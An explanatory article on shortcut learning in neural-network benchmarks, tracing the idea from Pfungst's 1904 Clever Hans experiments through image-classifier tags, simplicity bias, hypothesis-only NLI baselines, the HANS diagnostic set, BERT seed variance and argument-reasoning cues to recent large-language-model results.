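# Shortcut Learning and Clever Hans Solutions in Neural Network Benchmarks

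## The horse Clever Hans and the idea of a shortcut

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning systems to solve a test using a feature that happens to accompany the right answer, rather than the ability the test's designers meant to measure. Most work on it concerns neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers (weights) that a training procedure tunes on examples until the outputs are right. Nobody writes down the rule that a trained network follows, and a high score does not show which rule it is. Researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s.

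A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A cue is any feature of a test item that goes with the right answer, whether or not the test's makers intended it. In a set of animal photographs, the outline of a cow is a cue for "cow", and so is the grass she stands on. A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on data like the training data but fails when someone removes or reverses the unintended cue it uses. A Clever Hans solution is a right answer that comes from an unintended cue and that observers take as evidence of the skill under test. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, treats shortcuts and Clever Hans solutions as the same thing. Separating them is useful because a Clever Hans solution also needs observers who draw the wrong conclusion, as many did about the horse.

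### The tests of 1904

Hans was a horse owned by Mr von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, who exhibited him free of charge around noon each day in a courtyard in the north of Berlin. Hans tapped out numbers with his right forefoot and nodded or shook his head for yes and no. Asked to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped 9 and then 10. He gave the factors of 28, spelled words using a numbered table of letters, told the time, and picked out the tone that spoiled a chord. Experienced educators judged him to be at the level of a child of thirteen or fourteen. He also answered strangers while von Osten was away, which made a secret signal seem unlikely. In September 1904, a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for tricks and found none.

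The psychologist Carl Stumpf then began a closer investigation, which ran from 13 October to 29 November 1904, with his co-worker Oskar Pfungst in charge of the experiments. The first test described in *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) was to ask the horse a question when nobody present knew the answer. Pfungst alternated these trials with ones in which the questioner did know, so that tiredness or a bad mood could not explain a difference between them. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the total.

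| Task | Correct when the questioner did not know the answer | Correct when the questioner knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a numeral on a card | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Pointing out a written word | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |

In one run with the cards, von Osten asked the questions. When the card was an 8, Hans tapped 14 before von Osten had seen it and 8 afterward. When it was a 4, he tapped 8 before and 4 afterward. Pfungst attributed the few correct answers in the middle column to chance and concluded that Hans was picking up something from the people around him.

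To find out which sense Hans used to pick up cues, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders, 15 centimetres square, and stood where Hans could hear but not see him. In the 35 trials where the questioner was certainly out of sight, Hans gave two correct answers (6%). In 56 trials where he wore the same blinders but could see the questioner, 89% of his answers were correct. In an earlier test with smaller blinders, nobody could tell in 39 of the 108 trials whether Hans had peered round the edge, and 72% of those 39 answers were correct. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it seem that Hans needed no visual cue. When a control lets some of the cue through, its results can therefore be mistaken for proof of the skill.

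Pfungst found the signals by watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked slightly upward, and Hans stopped, with a reaction time of about 0.3 seconds. Both movements were unintentional. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* says the horse read facial expressions, but Pfungst states explicitly that the stop signal came from the movement of the head, not from the face. It worked even when the questioner's back was turned to Hans. Raised eyebrows also seemed to work, though Pfungst could not rule out that a small head movement accompanied them.

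Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. When he lowered his head slightly, Hans started tapping in 29 of 30 trials, whether or not anyone had asked a question. When Pfungst asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20 times. Hans also answered 14 for the sum of 3 and 4 when Pfungst stayed bent that long. When Pfungst leaned further forward halfway through a count, the tapping sped up in 31 of 34 trials. Von Osten leaned further forward when he expected a long count, which would explain why Hans tapped large numbers faster. Admirers had noticed the faster tapping, and it had seemed a sign of intelligence, as if Hans wanted to get through a long job.

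Hans's score collapsed when Pfungst removed the cue, and when Pfungst gave only the cue, Hans followed it whether or not the answer was correct. Together, these results are stronger evidence that Hans relied on the cue than either would be alone, since a horse might fail behind blinders for many reasons.

### The photographer's tag

More than a century later Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, ran much the same pair of tests on a computer program. They compared two image classifiers, programs that assign categories to pictures, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with twenty kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, that is, a network with many layers of units. The other was an older design, a Fisher vector classifier, which condenses the statistics of many small patches into one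 long list of numbers and separates the categories with a linear boundary. On horses the two were nearly level, at 81.60 for the network and 80.45 for the Fisher classifier. (The figures are average precision in per cent, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with horses above pictures without.)

What separated them was a relevance map, a picture of how much each pixel contributed to one particular decision. The method begins with the classifier's output score for "horse". It then works backwards through the layers and divides each unit's share of the score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each had contributed:

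$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the share of the score that unit $j$ has received, and $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$. Each step back through the network preserves the total, so the shares assigned to the pixels add up to the original score. Colouring each pixel by the size of its share produces a heat map over the photograph.

The neural network's map was bright on the horse and its rider, but the Fisher classifier's was brightest in the lower left corner, on a line of text naming the picture's source. Lapuschkin and colleagues found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures, where no one had noticed them for almost a decade. A map only suggests an explanation, so they then edited the pictures. When they cut out the tag, the Fisher classifier no longer found a horse, while the network's decision hardly changed. When they pasted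 the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher classifier's answer became "horse".

The tag cannot have produced the whole score, because four fifths of the horse pictures had none. The team sorted the heat maps of all the horse pictures into groups of similar ones and found four strategies. One relied on the horse and rider, so some of the score did depend on the animal. The others relied on hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping, a tag in upright pictures, and a tag in wide ones.

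The neural network was not the model that relied on the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this to its earlier training on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection whose categories include the zebra and the sorrel horse. However, the network had its own shortcut. It accepted only square pictures, so the preparation step padded the photographs to a square by repeating their border pixels. Around aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used the added blue strips as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing the padding method strongly changed its output. The researchers missed this shortcut when they looked through the maps by eye, and found it only through the automatic grouping.

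### Four classes of decision rule

The shortcut did not lower the benchmark score because the test pictures had the tags too. Researchers usually gather one collection of items, shuffle it and set part of it aside for testing. This is an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test. The test items come from the same distribution as the training data, so any accidental pattern in the collection appears in both. In an o.o.d. ("out of distribution") test, the items differ systematically from the training data, so some cues no longer work.

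Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use this difference to arrange decision rules in four nested classes. In their example, a small network learns to tell pictures of a star from pictures of a moon. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right.

1. The widest class holds every possible rule, useless ones included. "Say star if there is a white pixel" is such a rule, and it fails at once because both shapes are white.
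2. Within it lie the rules that get the training pictures right. Some of these go wrong on fresh pictures of the same kind.
3. A smaller class also passes an i.i.d. test. At least three rules do so here: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location.
4. The innermost class holds the intended solution, in this case shape, which keeps working when size or location changes.

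The network learned location. It did very well on new pictures with the old layout but no better than guessing on pictures where location no longer predicted the answer. The training pictures contained nothing to show that shape was the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues grant that which rule counts as intended depends on the observer, although people tend to have firm views about it. They add that a convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut, because it applies the same small filters everywhere in a picture, so a network's design matters as well as its data.

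An out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test exposes only the shortcuts that rely on cues it changes. Randomly varying the sizes of stars and moons, for example, would break a rule that counts pixels but not one based on location. A network that passed this test could still be using location or another shortcut.

Overfitting, memorisation and heuristics are related to shortcuts but distinct from them. Overfitting produces a rule that fits accidents of the training items and so fails even an i.i.d. test, whereas a shortcut passes that test because its cue is also present in the new items. A model has memorised a test item if the item and its answer were in its training data and it can repeat the answer without applying any rule. A heuristic is any simple rule that gives the right answer for many inputs but not all, and many shortcuts are heuristics.

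### Why training favours shortcuts

Training uses a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. It changes the weights in small steps, each chosen to lower the loss. Relying on any cue that predicts the label will lower the loss, whether or not the designers intended the network to use that cue. Geirhos and colleagues point out that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. When the network classifies nearly every training example correctly, little error remains to move the weights towards using other cues.

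Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that when several cues are available, a network will settle on the simplest. They measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone, with fewer pieces meaning a simpler feature. One piece is enough if all the negative examples lie below zero and all the positive ones above, but the boundary needs several if the two classes alternate in bands.

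One of their experiments stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, so either half was enough to give the label. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy on these stacks. Swapping the photographs at random between stacks had no effect, while swapping the digits left the networks unable to tell the classes apart. Still, a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4%.

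A second experiment shows that the preference can reduce accuracy even on an i.i.d. test, where shortcuts are supposed to help. The simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while several complex features were each right all of the time. Small networks relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95% on the test. After the researchers removed it from the data, the same networks learned the complex features and scored 100%.

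How far simplicity bias extends to ordinary data is less certain. Shah and colleagues built their datasets to test for it and offer the wider claim as a conjecture. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, explain that such work relies on semi-artificial images because there was no general, rigorous definition of a "feature" that could be applied to natural ones. They supply a definition and establish the bias under it, but only for networks with a single hidden layer, which are much simpler than the models that benchmarks now compare.

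*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). The researchers created artificial data with two features, a core one that agreed with the label 90% of the time and a less reliable one that they made more available, for instance by scaling it up. Because the features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would have put some weight on the less reliable one. The researchers therefore subtracted the ideal classifier's reliance on it from the network's and called the difference shortcut bias.

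When a shortcut feature was right 85% of the time but was 64 times larger than the core feature, networks relied on it more than the ideal classifier did, and the bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to introduce the bias. A standard image network showed the same bias on images of a coloured circle and a coloured square. It relied on the circle when the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, although the square's colour predicted the label better. Hermann and colleagues suggest that this may be why image classifiers can rely more on the background of a photograph than on the smaller object in front of it, and they suspect that something similar explains why these classifiers rely on texture.

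A cue's availability can vary, however. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found in experiments that the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation with the true label, so the two quantities are harder to separate than the artificial data suggest. The measure can also miss a second shortcut that a network learns later than the first, so a ranking of cues by availability may omit some of the shortcuts in a dataset.

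The photographer's tag does not fit this account neatly either, because the Fisher vector classifier ends in a linear model. Lapuschkin and colleagues instead attribute the shortcut to a small training set that lacked variety and to the way the classifier describes each region of a picture separately, which makes a tag that always sits in the same corner easy to single out. Several mechanisms seem to lead to shortcuts, and simplicity bias is the one that researchers have isolated best in neural networks.

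### Sub-skills and two kinds of error

People usually use a benchmark to learn about an ability behind it. Often they test a sub-skill, a simpler ability that they take to be necessary for a harder one. Pfungst did this when he checked whether Hans could at least count. He turned his back to a counting frame, had someone push a few balls aside, and asked Hans how many. Hans was wrong in all eight such trials, but right every time once the questioner knew the number. A horse that cannot count cannot be adding either, as long as counting is necessary for addition.

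If Pfungst had run only the trials in which he knew the number, Hans would have scored eight out of eight on counting. This would have been a pass without the skill, meaning a good score that comes from something other than the skill being tested. Geirhos and colleagues propose a rule of caution, adapted from animal psychology, that researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning adequately explains the result. They also recommend checking how well a model does without the intended features, for example by having it answer questions about a film without receiving the film. A cue-only baseline is the score of a model that sees only part of each item, too little to solve it as intended. If that baseline is high, a high score on the full items is weak evidence of the skill. A diagnostic set contains test items on which a specific shortcut gives the wrong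 answer. One example is HANS, a collection of sentence pairs aimed at word-overlap rules. Such checks also matter outside the laboratory, as with X-ray classifiers that recognise the hospital instead of the disease.

In the opposite error, a model has the skill but scores poorly because it does not use it or because the test prevents it from showing it. Von Osten defended his horse in this way. He held that Hans was stubborn, and visitors heard that the sensitive animal noticed when a questioner did not know the answer and lost respect for him. Such a defence is not absurd in principle, since blinders might well upset a horse, and Hans did tear at his lines trying to see round them. A rule of caution against generous readings does not help here, because it guards only against crediting too much skill. A comparison trial that keeps the disturbance but restores the cue can answer the objection.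 Wearing the same blinders, Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner, so the blinders themselves cannot explain why he was right only 6% of the time when he could not.

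## Word-overlap rules in natural-language inference

Natural-language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model receives a premise and a hypothesis and chooses one of three labels: "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" if the premise leaves it open. The task looks like a reasonable test of one part of language understanding, since a reader who cannot tell what a sentence implies has hardly understood it. Some researchers have also claimed that solving the task perfectly would take human-level understanding of language, a view quoted in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018).

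### How crowd workers wrote the sentences

Neural networks need many examples. SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference) supplied about 550,000 labelled pairs, and MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference) supplied about 425,000. Paid online workers (crowd workers) wrote the hypotheses. For SNLI, each worker saw a photo caption from Flickr and wrote three sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. MNLI used the same procedure with more varied premises, including fiction, personal letters and telephone speech.

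A worker who has to do this many times will look for quick methods. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) give the example of a caption about a woman who sells bamboo sticks and talks to two men on a loading dock. The entailed sentence, that at least three people were on the dock, only dropped detail. The neutral one added a purpose, that she sold the sticks to provide for her family. The contradiction was that she was not taking money for them. The instructions may have encouraged such habits. For a sample caption about two dogs running through a field, they gave "there are animals outdoors" as the entailed sentence, "some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the neutral one, and "the pets are sitting on a couch" as the contradiction. "Animal" and "outdoors" were later found to be among the words most typical of entailed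 hypotheses in SNLI.

### Guessing the label from the hypothesis alone

If workers use different words for different labels, a model can predict the label without the premise. Both teams tested this in 2018 by training a classifier on hypotheses only, which gives a cue-only baseline. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple program that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. Poliak and colleagues used a neural network that processes the words in order.

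| Test items | Always choosing the commonest label | fastText, hypothesis only | Neural network, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

To find the words responsible, Poliak and colleagues calculated how often each label accompanies a given word:

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

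Here $l$ is a label and $w$ is a word in the hypothesis. With three equally common labels, an uninformative word would score about 0.33 for each. In their SNLI count, "Nobody" appeared 52 times, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" scored 0.88 for contradiction, because a worker can contradict almost any activity in a photograph by writing that the person is asleep. "Tall" scored 0.93 for neutral and "instrument" 0.90 for entailment. Gururangan and colleagues found similar words, and "cat" was another sign of contradiction, probably because many of the photographs showed dogs. Length was also a cue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. No single word was very common, so the baseline's score came from many small cues.

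A high cue-only score can have causes other than careless writing. Poliak and colleagues tested their model on ten datasets. It clearly beat always choosing the most common label on six, and did no better than that on the other four. One of the six contains statements such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient". The model scored 86.6% on it, above the best published result for systems that read both sentences. It seems to have used background knowledge about which things have minds, which is a legitimate part of understanding language even though the model did not use the premise. On another dataset the cue was bad grammar. The researchers who built it had made false hypotheses by swapping in unsuitable words, so ungrammatical sentences were usually not entailed.

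The baselines show that the cues exist, but not how far an ordinary NLI model depends on them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided each test set into "easy" items, which fastText had labelled correctly without the premise, and "hard" items, which it had mislabelled. They then tested three strong models that read both sentences. The best of them scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that researchers had overestimated progress and that the models relied heavily on cues in the hypothesis.

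The second conclusion needs some qualification. The hard items were selected because the hypothesis-only classifier got them wrong. A model that used only the same cues would also get them wrong, so a score of 72.7% means that the model also used the premise. The hard set still contains cues. If every contradiction containing "no" is removed, the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed sentences and becomes a cue for those labels. Gururangan and colleagues recommended balancing cues across labels rather than deleting the easy items. Researchers still build hypothesis-only baselines with newer networks, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), which uses the pretrained model ELECTRA.

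### Three nested heuristics

A hypothesis-only baseline cannot detect cues that depend on both sentences, such as word overlap. Crowd workers often seem to have written entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words found in their premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, asked whether models had learned to treat word overlap as entailment. They built a diagnostic set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), to test for three heuristics.

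| Heuristic | The premise entails any hypothesis that ... | A pair where it is right | A pair where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | The banker near the judge saw the actor. → The banker saw the actor. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken run of words from the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
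| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | The lawyers resigned, or the artist slept. → The artist slept. |

The heuristics are nested. Every complete grammatical unit in the premise is also an unbroken run of words, and every such run uses only words from the premise. In "The senator near the lawyer danced", the words "the lawyer danced" form an unbroken run but not a grammatical unit, because the senator danced. To separate the heuristics, McCoy and colleagues excluded from each group any item that a narrower heuristic also covered.

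They generated the items from templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for nouns and verbs. For each heuristic, they used five templates on which it gave the right answer and five on which it gave the wrong one. Each template produced 1,000 items, for a total of 10,000 per heuristic and 30,000 in all.

McCoy and colleagues used two controls to rule out other explanations for a wrong answer. First, they chose a vocabulary in which every noun was a plausible subject for every verb and a plausible object for every verb that takes one. Otherwise, a model might reject "The book read the student" simply because books do not read, without comparing it with the premise. Second, they used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the MNLI training data in each relevant construction. This matters for verbs with more than one use. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not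 entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model could hardly learn this from training data in which "believed" only took a person as its object.

McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) matches words between the two sentences and has no information about word order. ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN combines them according to a grammatical tree. BERT was among the best models of the time. Its developers had trained it on a very large body of text, partly by having it predict hidden words, and McCoy and colleagues then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on MNLI. HANS has only two labels, so they counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

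All four models answered almost perfectly when the heuristics gave the right answer, but most of their scores were below 10% when the heuristics gave the wrong one. In the table below, each of the last three columns gives the mean of the published scores for the five templates on which one heuristic fails.

| Model | MNLI test | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72.4% | 1% | 3% | 3% |
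| ESIM | 77.3% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67.0% | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| BERT | 84.1% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

A model that was guessing would have scored near 50%. Scores this far below chance fit a model that answers "entailment" whenever the words overlap, just as Hans tapped to whatever number Pfungst's posture indicated. Some models followed this rule less strictly than others. BERT scored 39% when the premise mentioned two people joined by "and" and the hypothesis had one of them act on the other, but 0% on simple swaps of subject and object. For sentences like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it correctly answered about half the time that the sentence does not entail that the doctor resigned, but it never correctly answered that the sentence does not entail that the lawyer danced.

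### Why the rule pays in training

McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs that each heuristic covers and found that most had the label it predicts.

| Heuristic | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Share in which it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

A network can handle 133 of the 261 exceptions by adding a second shortcut, which labels a pair as a contradiction when only the premise contains a negation, as when "I don't care" is paired with "I care". That leaves 128 exceptions, and the overlap rule is then right in 94% of the remaining pairs it covers, so the network has less reason to abandon it.

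However, only 2,419 of MNLI's 392,702 training examples (0.6%) have a hypothesis made entirely of words from the premise, so the strict overlap rule can directly account for little of a model's MNLI score. HANS contains 30,000 such pairs. A model can score 84% on MNLI mostly without using the strict rule and still rely on overlap to answer HANS items. The HANS results show that the MNLI score did not measure sensitivity to sentence structure, but they do not show that the whole score came from overlap.

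### What the failure showed

The models' errors on HANS were almost all on non-entailed pairs, a pattern that reliance on word overlap would produce but general difficulty would not. McCoy and colleagues gave a sample of the items to 95 crowd workers, who averaged 76%, and to three linguists, who averaged 97%. The crowd workers made about as many mistakes on entailed pairs (75% correct) as on non-entailed ones (77%). HANS is harder for people than MNLI, on which crowd workers from the same platform score 92%. Some HANS sentences are known to mislead readers, such as "Before the actors presented the professors advised the manager", in which the professors at first seem to be what the actors presented.

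Another explanation is that the networks could not represent the grammar they needed. This fits DA, which has no access to word order, but it does not fit BERT well. McCoy and colleagues point to a 2019 study by Yoav Goldberg, which found that the same version of BERT did well at matching verbs with their subjects. That task requires telling a sentence's subject from its object, and so does rejecting "The lawyer visited the doctors" as a consequence of "The doctors visited the lawyer". Fine-tuning on MNLI probably did not erase this information, since MNLI is much smaller than BERT's original training text. They concluded that BERT most likely had the grammatical information and that MNLI had not made clear how it bears on inference. If so, BERT scored 0% on subject-object swaps because it did not use a sub-skill it had, and a failed test is not enough to show that a model lacks the sub-skills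 the test requires.

A further experiment supports the view that the training data was largely responsible. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new sentence pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its original size. The new pairs followed the HANS templates but repeated none of the HANS items. After retraining, ESIM, SPINN and BERT did very well on HANS, while DA still failed where word order mattered. On ordinary MNLI items, BERT's score rose slightly from 84.1% to 84.4%, but DA's fell from 72.4% to 66.0% and SPINN's from 67.0% to 63.9%.

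Good results after such training could mean that the models had only learned the templates, so the researchers repeated the experiment with some templates left out. In one run, BERT scored 100% on subject-object swaps without having seen any in the added data. In the same run, it now correctly rejected every pair like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" → "The senators ran". But it also wrongly rejected 97% of pairs like "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" → "The banker ran", which it had labelled perfectly before the extra training. This looks more like a reversed rule than an understanding of "unless" and "because". Passives showed a similar reversal, with BERT scoring 0% on entailed passive sentences when the added data contained only non-entailed ones.

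Training on HANS-like examples also helped somewhat beyond HANS. McCoy and colleagues also tested models on a separate set of comparisons, such as a sentence saying that one animal is not more nasty than another. These sentences used different vocabulary and a construction absent from HANS. The added training helped a great deal on the short sentences and modestly on the long ones. HANS-like examples can therefore weaken the general overlap rule, but a high HANS score after such training does not show that the model has replaced that rule with the right one.

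### One hundred copies of BERT

The 0% on swaps came from a single trained copy of BERT. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI one hundred times to see how much a result like this depends on chance. All the copies started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

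On ordinary MNLI items the copies were nearly interchangeable. Their scores ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and all hundred gave the right label on 66% of the items. On HANS they differed widely:

| HANS items on which the heuristic is wrong | Lowest copy | Mean | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lexical overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subject-object swaps only | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| All subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% |
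| All constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% |

BERT's complete failure on swaps in the first study was therefore bad luck, although the average copy still did far worse than guessing. Copies failed much more consistently on the subsequence items, where even the best got only 14% right. The claim that "BERT uses the overlap rule" is accurate for some copies but exaggerated for others.

McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that many different settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and that which one a network reaches depends on small accidents. Later work partly supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a 2022 finding by Juneja and colleagues about the same hundred networks. The copies that did relatively well on the lexical-overlap items and the copies that failed them lie in separate basins, which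 are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. The two groups therefore reached different solutions that an i.i.d. test cannot distinguish. Comparing two model designs by the HANS score of one copy of each gives weak evidence, because the spread between copies can exceed the difference between designs.

### Balancing the cues in a test of argument

Cues can also account for nearly all of a model's score. The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task gives a model a claim, a reason for it, and two candidate warrants, which are unstated assumptions that could link the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google. The alternative is that they all do, which would make the reason support the opposite claim.

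Early results suggested that the task had no easy cues. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced it, reported that a language model that chose between warrants by their wording scored at chance on the test items, and concluded that words and phrases alone could not solve the task. The best of twenty fine-tuned copies of BERT later reached 77%, three points below the average for people without training in the task.

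Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found this implausibly high for a model that lacked the necessary knowledge of the world, and looked for cues. They defined two measures for a cue $k$, such as a particular word:

$$\pi_k = \frac{\text{items where the warrant with } k \text{ is correct}}{\alpha_k}, \qquad \xi_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{n}$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the number of items in which exactly one of the two warrants contains the cue, and $n$ is the number of items in the dataset. The productivity $\pi_k$ is how often the cue points to the right warrant, and the coverage $\xi_k$ is how often the cue can be used. The strongest single cue was "not", with a productivity of 61% and a coverage of 64% over the whole dataset.

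Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the claim or the reason. Its best run still scored 71%. The word "not" alone cannot explain this score, because its productivity in the test items was only 52%, barely better than guessing. BERT must have combined it with other cues, and they found several, including "is", "do" and "cannot".

They attribute the remaining six points to the gains from giving BERT the reason (four points) and the claim (two points) along with the warrants. This step is less secure because it uses the best of twenty copies in each condition. The median copy did worse with the reason or the claim added than with the warrants alone.

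In their second experiment, which does not depend on that calculation, they made a mirror image of each item by negating the claim and swapping the correct and incorrect warrants. For example, when the claim becomes that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the same reason supports it only if all other search engines redirect to Google. Every warrant is now correct once and incorrect once, so a rule that uses only the warrants gets exactly half of the items right, whatever words it relies on. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50% on the mirrored test, and its best run reached 53%.

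Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. At the least, its 77% score was not evidence that it had. The case also shows that a low cue-only baseline from a weak model does not prove that a test is free of cues. BERT reached 71% using cues in the warrants, where the 2017 language model had detected no usable ones.

### Larger and newer models

Some models still score very differently on HANS. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a similar network with stronger pretraining, on MNLI and tested them on the full HANS dataset. BERT scored 52.4% and RoBERTa 74.5%. Half of the HANS items are entailments, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%, only slightly below BERT. If RoBERTa still got nearly all the entailed items right, it must have gotten about half of the non-entailed items right.

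Ravuru and Srivastava also tested which cues the two networks used. A language model proposed surface patterns, each written as a short program that checks for the pattern in a sentence pair. The researchers kept ten patterns that reliably accompanied one label. Another language model then edited sentence pairs to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and the researchers measured how much the classifier's answer changed. BERT's answers depended on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa's on six. The patterns found included word overlap and negation. One pattern raised the odds of its label about tenfold, yet neither network used it, so a cue in the data does not guarantee a shortcut in the model. The edits often removed several patterns together, so the measured effect of any one pattern is an upper limit.

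Retraining against these cues raised BERT's HANS score to 65.0% and RoBERTa's to about 78.6%. The most effective methods were versions of product-of-experts training, in which a second model learns from the cues alone and the main model gives less weight to examples that are easy for the second. But BERT trained this way scored only 23% to 30% on Adversarial NLI, where guessing among three labels would give 33%. *Lost in Inference* (2024), which evaluates large language models on both sets, explains that Adversarial NLI is harder to pass with a single fix because people wrote its hypotheses to fool a model, over three rounds with stronger models each time, whereas HANS uses a fixed list of templates.

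BERT and RoBERTa are small by current standards, and they learn NLI from MNLI itself. A large language model usually receives the task as a written instruction with few or no examples, so it need not learn MNLI's shortcuts in the same way. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested such models on six kinds of shortcut, including the three HANS heuristics and negation, using prompts with and without worked examples and prompts that had the model write out its reasoning first. It found that large language models frequently rely on shortcuts. The problem therefore probably did not end with BERT, but results from 2024 models cannot settle how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

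One of the HANS templates puts a clause after a verb such as "said", which leaves open whether the clause is true. A verb such as "knew" implies that it is true. *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023) found that both kinds of construction confused the large language models of that time, which already had moderate to low scores on inferences that most people find trivial. *Negation* (2025) reports that larger models can handle negation better, contrary to earlier findings, although the result depends on the language and on how long and explicit the premise is.

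A low score from a prompted model is also harder to interpret than a low score from BERT. According to *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025), large language models given only instructions or a few examples remain less accurate at NLI than models fine-tuned for it, so some of their errors may have nothing to do with overlap. Comparing errors on entailed and non-entailed items, as McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen did for people, would help distinguish reliance on overlap from general unreliability. A model that relies on overlap should err on the non-entailed items, while a generally unreliable model should err on both kinds.

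High scores are also harder to interpret now. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published the HANS items and the code that generates them in 2019, so a language model trained on later web text may have been trained on either. This could matter a great deal, because in their own retraining experiment a modest number of sentence pairs built on the same templates turned failure into near-perfect performance without always teaching the right rule. HANS remains useful for a model whose training data is known. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025), for example, keeps HANS out of the fine-tuning data and uses it to check whether a version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights has picked up the heuristics from MNLI. Even there, the pretraining text could include HANS.

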